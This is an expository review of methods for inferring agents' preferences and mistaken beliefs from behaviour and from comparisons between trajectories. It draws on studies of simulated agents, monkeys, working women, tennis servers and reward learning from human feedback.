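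Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers two common sources of odd behaviour, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their agents discount a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1 and delays in days, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

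Agents whose priorities change over time may or may not foresee the change. Evans and colleagues illustrate this on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which leads past a donut store, and she gives in to temptation there. She is "Naive" because she plans as if her later self will share her present priorities. Beth has similar tastes but is "Sophisticated". She knows she would also give in on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one.

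The learner infers the agent's utilities, its initial probabilities about hidden facts, its type (including whether it discounts at all), its discount rate k and its noise level. It gives every combination on a grid the same prior weight, then reweights each by how likely it would be to produce the observed walk. This gives a probability for each combination.

When the noodle shop is closed, another good explanation for Beth's detour is that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and carried on to the vegetarian café. Evans and colleagues show that the learner's conclusions about her belief and her preference depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, the detour is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her liking for noodles would not affect her route, so the detour is no evidence of how much she likes them. Reporting only the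 learner's average estimate of each quantity would hide this connection.

The model allows fewer kinds of false belief than the ambiguity theorems, which leave P̂ unrestricted. Its agents may be wrong about whether a restaurant is open, but they know how streets work and interpret what they see correctly, so they correct the mistake when they reach the door. The model also has only a few utilities, which attach to restaurants. These limits leave the learner with a few possible explanations instead of infinitely many.

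### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the two walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the agent had accurate knowledge and saw two earlier episodes that suggested it preferred the vegetarian café. One group then saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. Each participant scored four explanations from 1 to 3, all drawn from the most common answers in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation got the highest average score for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. Participants gave lower scores to explanations such as a wish for variety or a fondness for long walks.

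The second experiment removed the background information. Participants saw a single walk, knew nothing about the agent's tastes and weren't told that it was well informed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, this time in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into four categories. False beliefs and plain preferences now came up more often than temptation. For Alice, people suggested that she didn't know about the nearer donut store or that she preferred the farther one. For Beth, one person wrote that the agent had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the vegetarian café.

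The model ranked the same three explanations highest for both walks. It gave temptation less weight because few pairs of utilities fit that explanation, while many fit a simple lack of knowledge. A Naive agent takes Alice's route only if she likes the vegetarian café more than donuts, but not so much more that she can resist them.

The two experiments suggest that people probably stop using false beliefs as an explanation once they hear that the agent is well informed. But the experiments don't isolate this effect, because the first group also had evidence about the agent's tastes and scored a fixed list instead of writing their own answers.

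In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut store twice and the vegetarian café once. Of these people, 54% said that the agent preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 59%. Nearly all should have said that it preferred donuts if they had simply counted choices. The result is therefore good evidence against counting, but it doesn't show well that people lean towards the café, because an even split is within the published margin of error of 7 points, and the usual formula for 50 people gives a wider margin of 14 points.

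All these agents were lines on a map, so they had no actual beliefs to recover. The experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They don't show whether people's explanations are a good guide for a learner, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, which can't explain their actions. They can study an animal's long-term behaviour with inverse rational control, which assumes that the animal has a possibly mistaken internal model of its task and acts as well as it can according to that model. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had earlier used a similar idea to model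 how people attribute beliefs and desires together, with a partially observable decision process.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested the method on a simulated forager with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, at fixed rates. The forager can't see inside, but each box shows a colour that hints at whether it holds food. The forager can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. Pressing and travelling carry penalties. After a press, the forager knows the box is empty, because either it was already empty or the forager has just taken the food.

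The learner sees the colours, movements, presses and rewards. It must infer the rates that the forager assumes, how informative it thinks the colours are, and how it weighs the costs. It does this in rounds:

1. Start with a guess at all these numbers, and solve the planning problem for a forager that holds them.
2. Use the record to estimate what such a forager would have believed about each box at each moment. This gives the learner a probability distribution over the forager's own probabilities.
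3. Adjust the numbers to make the recorded actions and the estimated changes of belief more likely, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

Wu and colleagues gave their forager false assumptions. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, while the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10. It also overestimated how informative the colours were. The learner recovered parameter values close to the forager's own from 5,000 time steps, and its estimates of the forager's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones.

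The fitted forager expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the actual forager did, which should have made it press more. But the fit also gave it a larger penalty for pressing, and the two errors largely cancelled. When Wu and colleagues ran a new simulation with the fitted numbers, the simulated forager chose actions, divided its time and spaced its presses much as the original had. They present this as a success, and the fit does predict behaviour well. But because the behaviour was so similar, they couldn't have used it to determine which combination of optimism and pressing penalty was the true one.

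Suppose, for example, that a forager presses three steps after emptying the first box and has seen no colours since. With its false rates, it thinks food is 44% likely, whereas a forager with accurate rates would think 37%. The learner can explain the same wait by false rates and a higher pressing cost, or by accurate rates and a lower one. Changing colours help to separate these explanations because they raise and lower the forager's beliefs while the cost stays the same. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

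### From simulated foragers to monkeys

Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement. In their task, a target called a firefly appears briefly on the ground of a virtual world. The agent steers towards where it was and earns a reward for stopping close enough. The agent has no landmarks, so it must judge its position from optic flow, the apparent motion of the ground's texture as the agent moves.

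The experimenter knows where the agent is but not what it perceives, because the noise in its senses can't be observed. The learner therefore has to average over many possible sequences of perceptions, computing the beliefs that each would lead to. Solving a new planning problem for every candidate model would take far too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks once, with the assumed model as an extra input, to provide the policy for any candidate. From 500 trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each, the method recovered how strongly each simulated agent thought its controls moved and turned it, along with a parameter of its reward.

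Varying the distance to the target helps distinguish a mistaken belief from an undemanding goal. Suppose an agent always stops short. If it ignores optic flow and thinks its controls carry it 10% farther than they do, it will stop about 9 cm short of a target 1 metre away and 36 cm short of one 4 metres away. If it doesn't mind being 20 cm away, it will stop 20 cm short at both distances. At least two distances are therefore needed to tell these explanations apart, and two are enough if there are no other explanations.

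*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends the foraging work with simulated neural recordings. It first fits the model to behaviour, then looks for the inferred beliefs in the neural activity. In a real brain, this could provide evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from actions alone.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) is the first application to real animals. Monkeys performed the firefly task with a joystick, and the fitted model captured their behaviour. It indicated that a monkey changes how much weight it gives its senses when the joystick behaves unexpectedly. A fully confident agent would not react to surprise in this way. Chen also infers that the monkey values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

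That second finding needs more caution. A monkey that overestimates how badly it steers round corners would also neglect targets at the side. The fitted model includes several beliefs, among them the monkey's assumed level of sensory noise, but it can't attribute behavior to a belief it doesn't include. The researchers could check the model's inferences against the right answer for a simulated agent, but not for a monkey.

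### What the recovery depends on

This is consistent with the theorem that any belief can fit any policy with some reward, because inverse rational control restricts the possible rewards. Wu and colleagues assume from the start that the forager values food, setting its value at 1 and measuring all costs against it, so the learner cannot conclude that the forager dislikes food and is badly mistaken about where to find it.

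The method also assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about a few numbers in it. The learner knows the same structure and the true values of those numbers. The method assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by a known rule and plans well, apart from softmax noise. In the foraging study, it also assumes that the agent sees the same colours as the experimenter. The simulated agents met all these conditions by design.

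Other methods need different information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an older approach that checks whether the agent chose the best action for each of a finite set of beliefs. This requires a record of the agent's beliefs alongside its actions, which an animal does not supply. The paper's own algorithms are for stopping problems, where someone gathers evidence until they feel ready to decide. These algorithms cover a narrower range of tasks, but they do not require the learner to know how likely the person's observations were in each state, or to solve the full planning problem.

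Researchers who study human perception use a related method. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* models sensory uncertainty and the cost of action together, so a person's lag in following a moving dot with a cursor may partly reflect the cost of action as well as poor eyesight.

### Faithful updating of a wrong model

The forager with two boxes is both uncertain and confidently wrong. It doesn't know whether a box holds food, and it revises that belief correctly after every colour and press, but it uses false rates that it never questions. Just after emptying the first box it is too optimistic, as the three-step wait showed. After ten steps without a colour it is slightly too pessimistic, putting the chance of food at 65% instead of 67%. Its button presses show that it is unsure about the food, but not that it doubts the rates.

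In the formula for updating beliefs, the forager's uncertainty is in b, while their mistakes are in P̂ and Ô. Checking reduces the uncertainty in b, but can make the belief less accurate if the model is wrong. Consider a cleaner who can work in the noodle shop only when it is closed, and who thinks "open" on its sign means closed and "closed" means open. They value the closed shop at 10, the open one at 0 and a coffee at 6. At even odds, reading the sign is worth 7 to them, just as it is to the hungry person. Both go to the shop when the sign says "open" and to the café when it says "closed". The earlier conclusion that a trip to the sign reveals a liking for noodles therefore holds only if we assume the person understands the sign correctly. Otherwise, the trip shows only that they care whether the shop is open and are unsure whether it is.

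A learner can distinguish the hungry person from the cleaner by what they do on arrival. The hungry person sits down to eat, while the cleaner finds a room full of diners and leaves. If the cleaner considers it possible that they misread signs, they can learn from this. Suppose they give this possibility a probability of 1%, and expect to find diners on 90% of such visits if they misread signs and on 10% if they don't. After three visits that end among diners, the probability is 88%. If they started at exactly zero, Bayes' rule would keep it at zero, and they would have to attribute every visit to bad luck. A learner who watches long enough can tell these two cleaners apart, because only the one who started at 1% changes habits.

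The simulated forager resembles the cleaner who started at zero. Over thousands of steps, a real animal might well notice that food appears less often than it expected, and a learner that assumes fixed beliefs would blend the animal's early and late models into one. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could also test for mistakes about structure, such as a superstition that two unrelated boxes fill up together, but the experimenter has to think of the superstition first and add it to the list.

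*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) makes a similar distinction from the perspective of a language-model agent. It argues that earlier systems looked for information missing from their instructions but often overlooked errors in their own assumptions about how the environment works. The paper's agent, InfoSeeker, reviews what has happened so far, acts to gather information, summarises the results and revises its plan. Some of those actions test its model of the environment, so an observer could use them as evidence that the agent doubts the model. The forager's presses could never provide such evidence.

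Memory is another source of false beliefs. Inverse rational control assumes that agents have perfect recall, but someone looking for a lost phone may be reasoning well from a faded memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, model this with a simulated maze. The agent can look at an object in a side room and must then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At every step, it forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. It forms its beliefs from what it still remembers, and its policy is optimal for an agent that forgets at this rate.

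The agent's behaviour changed with the level of forgetting, θ. With θ = 0, it looked once and walked to the right place. With θ = 0.4, it stayed to collect more sightings. A single sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but with five sightings there is a 70% chance that at least one lasts that long. With θ = 0.7, the agent went back to look again after forgetting. With θ = 1, it guessed without looking. It was as uncertain as possible, but it didn't check because it would forget the answer at once.

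Zhu and colleagues could recover an agent's θ within 100 observed steps and track what it believed at each moment. They propose that an assistant could use this to decide whether a person needs a reminder or directions. Their learner knew the maze, the form of forgetting and the agent's goal. For a learner that doesn't know the goal, rechecking is ambiguous again. Someone who goes back twice to look at the stove may have a poor memory, or may remember well and be very afraid of fire.

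## Field data from economics without the assumption of accurate beliefs

Researchers who study foragers and monkeys design the task themselves, so they know what the animal could be wrong about. Economists mostly work with records of ordinary life, such as who took a job each year. Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices determine the remaining rewards only once the analyst supplies the discount factor, the beliefs, the distribution of momentary tastes and the reward of one action in each state.

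Most economists assume that people have rational expectations. Others ask people what they expect, and the answers can be far from the truth. But nobody can survey the people in old records. In *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) therefore try to recover both beliefs and preferences from choices alone. Their 2018 working paper of the same title gives the proofs and a full set of estimates.

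### Choices that change as the end nears

A person who makes the same kind of decision every year until a known final date may choose differently as that date approaches, even if their rewards and beliefs never change. Cao and colleagues showed that such shifts can determine the reward when the learner knows the dynamics. An and colleagues use them to estimate the beliefs as well, assuming softmax choice with a known discount factor and λ = 1.

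Two states (1 and 2) and two actions (a and b) are enough to show the steps:

1. Let L_t be the log-odds of choosing a over b in state 1 at date t. Let D be how much more likely the person thinks state 1 is to follow a than b, and let g_t be how much more they value being in state 1 than in state 2. Then

   L_t = r(1, a) − r(1, b) + γ D g_{t+1}

2. The rewards are the same at every date, so they vanish from the change between dates (written Δ):

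   ΔL_t = γ D Δg_{t+1}

3. The softmax rule also implies v_t(s) = Q_t(s, b) − log π_t(b | s). Let m_t be log π_t(b | 1) − log π_t(b | 2), and let S be how much more likely the person thinks state 1 is to follow b from state 1 than from state 2. Then

   Δg_t = γ S Δg_{t+1} − Δm_t

4. Using step 2 to replace both changes in g gives

   ΔL_{t−1} = γ S ΔL_t − γ D Δm_t

The learner can measure every L and m, so only the beliefs S and D are unknown. Each equation needs three consecutive dates, so four dates give the two required equations. With J states, the method needs 2J dates. After solving for the beliefs, the learner can recover the rewards if it fixes the reward of one action at zero. If the record includes the final date, the learner can read reward differences directly from the choices made then, because those choices have no later consequences.

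The theorem that any belief fits any policy still holds at each date separately, but here a single reward function has to fit all the dates, which restricts the beliefs.

The method also needs choices to respond to the deadline in enough states. In the two-door corridor, suppose the building closes at a fixed time. Someone who likes the left door for itself takes it 80% of the time until closing, while someone who cares only about the rooms takes it closer to 50% of the time as closing approaches. The deadline can distinguish a liking for doors from a liking for rooms, but not the library lover from the coffee drinker who believes the rooms are swapped, because both idle the same way once in a room and the equations for the rooms add no constraints.

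### How thin the evidence can be

Even where the method works in principle, opposite goals can produce almost the same data. For example, two shopkeepers have leases that end on the same day. Every month, each decides whether to advertise, and the next month is either busy or quiet.

The first values a busy month at 1 and a quiet one at 0, and thinks advertising brings customers in. If the current month is busy, they put the chance that the next is also busy at 80% with advertising and 30% without it. If the current month is quiet, they put the chance of a busy next month at 30% with advertising and 10% without it. The second prefers quiet months by the same amount and thinks advertising drives customers away. They put the chance of a busy next month at 30% with advertising and 80% without it if the current month is busy, and at about 5% and 25% if it is quiet.

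With γ = 0.9, each shopkeeper advertises 50% of the time in a busy final month, 61% in a busy second-to-last month, and 65% in a busy third-to-last month. Counting back from the end, their rates first differ in the fourth month, at 65.8% and 65.7%. The gap grows further back but stays below half a percentage point, so a learner would need tens of thousands of observed choices to detect it.

This small gap comes from step 3, where the assumed form of the noise links the value of a state to how often the person picks b there. If momentary tastes follow a slightly different distribution, the resulting error could easily exceed the gap. The argument therefore depends on assuming that rewards and beliefs stay the same over time and that the learner knows the distribution of the noise.

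### Women's decisions to work

An and colleagues apply the method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Their sample has 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 and 23,225 yearly observations. Each household decides every year whether the wife works, through age 60. They group annual household income as low (up to $17,000), medium, or high (above $150,000).

An and colleagues assume that all households share the same tastes and beliefs, and that high-income households with a working wife know their true odds. The table compares estimated beliefs about next year's income with the actual frequencies, each listed in the order low, medium, high.

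| Income now | Wife works | Believed chances | Actual chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 39.4%, 35.5%, 25.2% | 74.7%, 25.0%, 0.2% |
| Low | Yes | 56.5%, 28.3%, 15.2% | 75.2%, 24.7%, 0.2% |
| Medium | No | 24.3%, 55.6%, 20.1% | 6.9%, 92.1%, 1.1% |
| Medium | Yes | 33.0%, 43.2%, 23.8% | 3.9%, 94.7%, 1.4% |
| High | No | 45.0%, 30.5%, 24.5% | 0.7%, 23.7%, 75.6% |
| High | Yes | assumed accurate | 0.2%, 29.7%, 70.1% |

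An and colleagues conclude that households are too optimistic when their income is low and too pessimistic when it is high. But the estimates are hard to believe if taken literally. They imply that a household living on $17,000 or less, with the wife at home, thinks it has a one-in-four chance of making more than $150,000 the following year, and thinks it is more likely to stay poor if she takes a job. It seems more likely that the belief estimates reflect something the model leaves out, such as a taste for work that changes with age.

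Part of the problem is the row that they assume to be accurate. Choices reveal only how beliefs differ from one row to another. Moving 15 percentage points from "high" to "medium" in every row, including the assumed one, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The poor household's one-in-four chance then falls to about one in ten. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some such assumption, and choices cannot test it. (The estimated rewards don't depend on it.)

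The beliefs are also hard to infer from the data because they have little effect on behaviour. An and colleagues simulate that if the women knew the true odds, the share working at age 55 would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% in low-income households and by about 1.5 points in medium-income ones, and would fall from 65.0% to 61.2% in high-income ones. Errors in belief of tens of percentage points thus change the share working by less than four points. A learner that infers beliefs from behaviour may therefore explain a small unexplained change in behaviour with an enormous error in belief.

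The predicted effect of the deadline is also small. Between ages 55 and 58, the fitted share working changes by 0.1 percentage points for low-income women, hardly at all for medium-income women and by 0.3 points for high-income women. If the observations are spread evenly over the ages, there are about 1,060 per age, and the standard error of the share working is 1.5 points even before splitting the sample by income. Most of the change occurs in the last two years, when health and retirement plans may be changing too.

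The data could refute the assumption that rewards and beliefs are stable. With 22 ages and three income groups, the method gives 40 equations for eight unknown belief differences, and a changing taste for work would generally violate some of them. An and colleagues instead test whether the choices vary enough for the equations to have a unique solution, and they do. As with several environments, if the extra equations did not hold, that would not show which assumption was wrong.

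The method seems more useful for correcting estimates of rewards than for measuring beliefs. An and colleagues simulated people with false beliefs, then estimated their rewards on the assumption that the beliefs were accurate. The estimates of the three rewards were off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and larger samples didn't reduce the errors. When they estimated beliefs as well, the reward estimates were close to the true values. But even with 2,500 people followed for six periods, the standard errors of some believed probabilities were about 0.3 or more.

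### When there is no final date

Without a final date, people in the same state choose the same way every year, and there are no shifts to use. An and colleagues then need a second state variable, w, alongside the one people may be wrong about, x. An interest rate that everyone can look up is the kind of variable they have in mind. They make several assumptions about it:

- People have accurate beliefs about how w changes.
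- The changes in w are independent of those in x.
- The reward depends on w in a straight line.

They also assume that the learner knows what people believe about x after one reference action, and they fix that action's reward at zero.

The learner can then calculate the value of the reference action in every state. Next, it compares the log-odds of choices at evenly spaced values of w. Each step in w changes the reward by the same amount, so the reward cancels when the learner subtracts each change in the log-odds from the next. The remaining difference comes from expected future value, and the learner can use it to solve for the beliefs about x if w takes at least two more values than x does.

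Economists more often use an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects people's expectations but not their rewards. Assuming that rewards are linear in w is weaker, because it lets w affect rewards directly. But if w is a wage and people value the second hundred dollars less than the first, rewards are not linear in w, and a researcher using the method would wrongly attribute the nonlinearity to beliefs.

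Extra values of w would give more equations than the solution needs, which could reveal that the reward is nonlinear. The data can also show whether the choices vary enough for a unique solution. The assumption that people are right about w needs outside evidence, such as a survey, because an error about w can change the log-odds in the same way as an error about x. The method therefore still assumes rational expectations, but only about w.

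### What tennis servers believe about their serves

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) instead assume a known goal in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, as the theorems for known goals require. In a service game, one player serves every point until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The server's choice of where to aim each serve should then reveal what they believe about their chances.

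The data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional tennis matches serve by serve. Anderson and colleagues concentrate on hard-court matches between ten pairings of six men who had all been ranked number one, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. Each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve to each place lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances may depend on the score and on where the server aimed the last two first serves. Anderson and colleagues call the effect of those earlier serves muscle memory.

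A typical pairing has only 100 to 200 service games, while an unrestricted description of serves and outcomes would need 2,980 probabilities. The tennis study therefore uses a model with 44 parameters, 32 of them for the outcomes. Rawat and Rust (Rust also co-wrote the tennis study) say that the servers' beliefs can be identified because the reward is known and the beliefs are subject to restrictions of this kind.

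If both players were in equilibrium and the server mixed all three directions, each direction would give the same chance of winning. Otherwise the server could gain by serving in a better direction more often. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings. They calculate that the best sequence of serves would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic did not adapt. Small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%.

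These missed gains could come from false beliefs or from poor planning. To find out which, Anderson and colleagues fit three models of the server. The server plans for the whole game in the first, tries to win the current point in the second, and thinks only about the current serve in the third. For each model, they estimate the beliefs that would make the observed serves sensible, apart from random shocks.

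Anderson and colleagues usually reject the model that considers only the current serve, because players aim differently when they have a second serve in reserve. Players serve to the body about twice as often on second serves as on first serves. The researchers nearly always reject the whole-game model, because it implies beliefs that are too pessimistic given what happened. In most pairings, the model that fits best is a server who tries to win the current point and has somewhat wrong beliefs about which serves work. Given those beliefs, planning further ahead would gain the server almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the servers optimise well and that the main problem is their beliefs.

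The conclusion depends on both the server's goal and how the server plans, since the same serves imply pessimistic beliefs under one model and only mildly mistaken beliefs under another. Rejecting a model because it implies beliefs too far from the truth partly restores the assumption that players' beliefs are roughly accurate. The size of any inferred error also depends on the noise parameter λ. If a player considers only the current second serve and aims left twice as often as at the body, the believed difference in winning chances is 3.5 percentage points when λ = 0.05 and 7 percentage points when λ = 0.1.

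The inference that players are mistaken depends mainly on knowing their goal. That assumption is much safer here than in the study of working women, because professionals plainly want to win. But they want to win the match, so a server may aim at a less effective spot now to keep the receiver guessing later. A server who does this deliberately has accurate beliefs and plans further ahead than any of the three models allows. Anderson and colleagues recognise that a receiver would eventually learn a predictable strategy, and find that less predictable strategies also beat the ones players use. This makes long-term planning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, and serve directions alone cannot show whether a player is mistaken or is planning across games.

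Anderson and colleagues also tested the assumption that the true outcome probabilities stay the same over the years. In the model with muscle memory, they could not reject it for any of the ten pairings. But the servers' choices did change over time in most pairings, so a single set of estimated beliefs may mix earlier beliefs with later ones.

Other researchers dispute that there is much error to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analyzes nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and finds that men's win rates were very close to equilibrium and women's somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer to the theory. Anderson and colleagues reply that pooling serves hides differences that depend on previous serves. When they leave muscle memory out of their own model, they reject equal chances of winning in only two of the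 ten pairings. The evidence for false beliefs therefore depends heavily on how the model treats muscle memory, which they estimate from fairly few games.

### Wrong priors about what the options are worth

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study one-off choices by people who don't know exactly what each option is worth. Such a person starts with a prior, which may be wrong, and can pay for better information before choosing. For two options, the model implies

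log [p₁/p₂] = log [p̄₁/p̄₂] + (u₁ − u₂)/λ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing each option when their actual values are u₁ and u₂, and λ is the cost of a unit of information. Before learning anything, the person expects to choose the options with average probabilities p̄₁ and p̄₂, which therefore depend on the prior.

Suppose noodles are better than the café today by exactly λ. Someone who expected to choose noodles half the time has a 73% chance of choosing them today, while someone whose prior led them to expect to choose noodles only 20% of the time has a 40% chance. A surprise improvement in today's noodles changes only the last term, while news the person had in advance can change the averages too. An analyst who observes enough variation of both kinds can therefore separate payoffs from expectations.

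Kristensen and Zhu prove that, with sufficient variation, choices identify the systematic parts of the payoffs even when the analyst doesn't know people's prior and that prior is wrong. Choices also identify the prior if people don't differ in ways hidden from the analyst. If they do, the analyst must assume that the prior is not too far from the true distribution in order to identify it.

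## Learning from choices between shown trajectories instead of actions

A person's actions depend on where they think the actions lead. A learner can remove some of that dependence by showing people what happened and asking which outcome they prefer. Suppose the coffee drinker who thinks the rooms are swapped watches one film of a robot taking the left door into the library and another of it taking the right door into the café. This person went left 80% of the time when acting, but will probably choose the second film because they can see that the robot reaches the café.

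This kind of data is already common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two short trajectories or two chatbot answers, and a program fits a reward function to their choices.

### Three ways to score a sequence

The usual assumption is that a person gives each sequence a score, and that the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in scores. For a sequence that runs from s₀ to s_T, with actions a₀ to a_{T−1}, researchers have proposed three scores:

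| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) |
| Cumulative advantage | Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − v(sₜ)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + v(s_T) |

Partial return adds up the rewards in the steps shown and ignores what comes next. Cumulative advantage rates each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, introduced it under the name of regret, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Bootstrapped return adds the value that the person puts on the last state shown. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed this third model and let v be any function, however mistaken. (They leave out discounting, and v has no bonus for randomness.)

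### The grid that might wrap around

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly thinks that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it reappears on the right, near the treasure. In sequence A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge, and in sequence B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B.

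Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The robot starts in the second cell, and the treasure, worth 10, is in the seventh. Someone who believes in the wrap-around thinks the leftmost cell is one step from the treasure and values that cell at 9, though its real value is 4. The fourth cell, where B ends, is worth 7 with or without the wrap-around.

| Model of the person | Scores of A and B, false belief | Chooses A | Scores of A and B, accurate belief | Chooses A |
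|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1, −2 | 73% | −1, −2 | 73% |
| Cumulative advantage | 0, −3 | 95% | −2, 0 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return | 8, 5 | 95% | 3, 5 | 12% |

The last two models predict the same choices here because both sequences start in the same cell. But they lead a learner to different conclusions about the person who chooses A 95% of the time.

A learner that assumes partial return has to explain the choice using only the rewards of the steps shown. It infers that the step left is worth 3 more than the two steps right combined, and so mistakes an expectation of treasure for a preference for moving left.

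A learner that knows the real map and assumes the person chooses between trajectories by cumulative advantage finds that the person considers pushing left the best action at the edge. On the real map, this push leaves the robot where it is, so the learner infers that the person wants the robot to push against the wall. A robot trained on the inferred reward goes to the left edge from any of the first three cells and stays there.

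A learner that assumes bootstrapped return needs more comparisons, but it can recover both the reward and the mistake. For example, it can offer a choice between a robot that pushes left at the edge and stays put, and one that just stands at the edge. Both trajectories end at the edge, so the mistaken value of 9 cancels, and the learner can infer from the choice only that a push lowers the reward by 1.

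### The two axioms and the Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if a person's preferences satisfy two axioms:

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between uncertain infinite futures. They prefer the future with the higher expected total reward, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
2. **Alignment.** The person has one imagined way for events to continue, made up of a policy and believed dynamics P̂. They prefer one short sequence to another exactly when they prefer the infinite future that starts with the first and continues in the imagined way to the one that starts with the second.

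The imagined continuation must also spend the same long-run share of its time in each state wherever it starts.

The Alignment Theorem then establishes that some pair of functions r and v expresses the person's choices between short sequences through the bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, r also expresses their preferences between infinite futures. This holds even if P̂ is wrong.

The first part holds because the imagined continuation earns the same average reward per step from every state. If we subtract that average from every reward, the value of a whole future becomes the sum of the shown rewards plus a finite number for the last state. The person's beliefs affect only that number and the average, which shifts every reward equally.

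For the second part, the proof compares sequences that end in the same state, so that v cancels. It measures each reward against mixtures of the best and worst steps. Suppose someone prefers 100 books to 59 coffees and 41 empty cups, but not to 61 coffees and 39 empty cups. If an empty cup counts as 0 and a coffee as 1, a book is worth about 0.6. Such comparisons determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Amin and Singh's gambles measured rewards in much the same way but relied on the agent's beliefs about the odds, whereas here the person can count the coffees and empty cups.

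The proof lets any state follow any action, so it uses sequences that no real environment would produce. The shaping ambiguity returns if the learner shows only possible sequences, outcomes are deterministic, and both sequences in each pair start in the same state. This is harmless while the real dynamics stay the same, because the shaping follows the transitions that actually happened. Letting the sequences in a pair start in different states removes the ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the related point that demonstrations compare only paths from the same start, and so leave more ambiguity than comparisons between arbitrary paths.

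### Two simulated people with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid whose top right corner gives a reward of 1. One simulated person knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued every corner highly. Each chose between random three-cell sequences according to the bootstrapped model.

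The learner recovered the same reward from both. When no pair of trajectories ended in the same cell, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 50 unknowns, a reward and a value for each cell, so it needed 300 comparisons per unknown. Learning slowed considerably when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the imagined future then far outweighed the shown rewards. Adding pairs that ended in the same cell sped up learning again, most of all when the values were large.

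An error of 0.1 may still be too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when the reward includes some of v. In their example, the agent can reach a goal worth M only through an intermediate state worth −1, and afterwards it spends a long time in a neutral state. With M = 20 and a wait of 100 steps, the full cycle earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the learner assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1, a twentieth of M, then staying there seems to earn 1 per step, more than the full cycle does. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step.

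They also prove that the common method can produce an extreme form of this error. If people judge by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes they judge by partial return, and each pair shows two single moves from the same state, then the fitted reward is v plus a constant. They suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult in practice.

### Why actions alone do not separate goals from beliefs

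When a person chooses an action, the learner never sees which next state they expected. The value function is arbitrary whether the data are actions or comparisons between trajectories, but in a comparison it applies to a last state that the person and the learner can both see. Marklund and Van Roy expect comparisons to need weaker assumptions because the person can judge from the outcomes shown whether their goals are being met.

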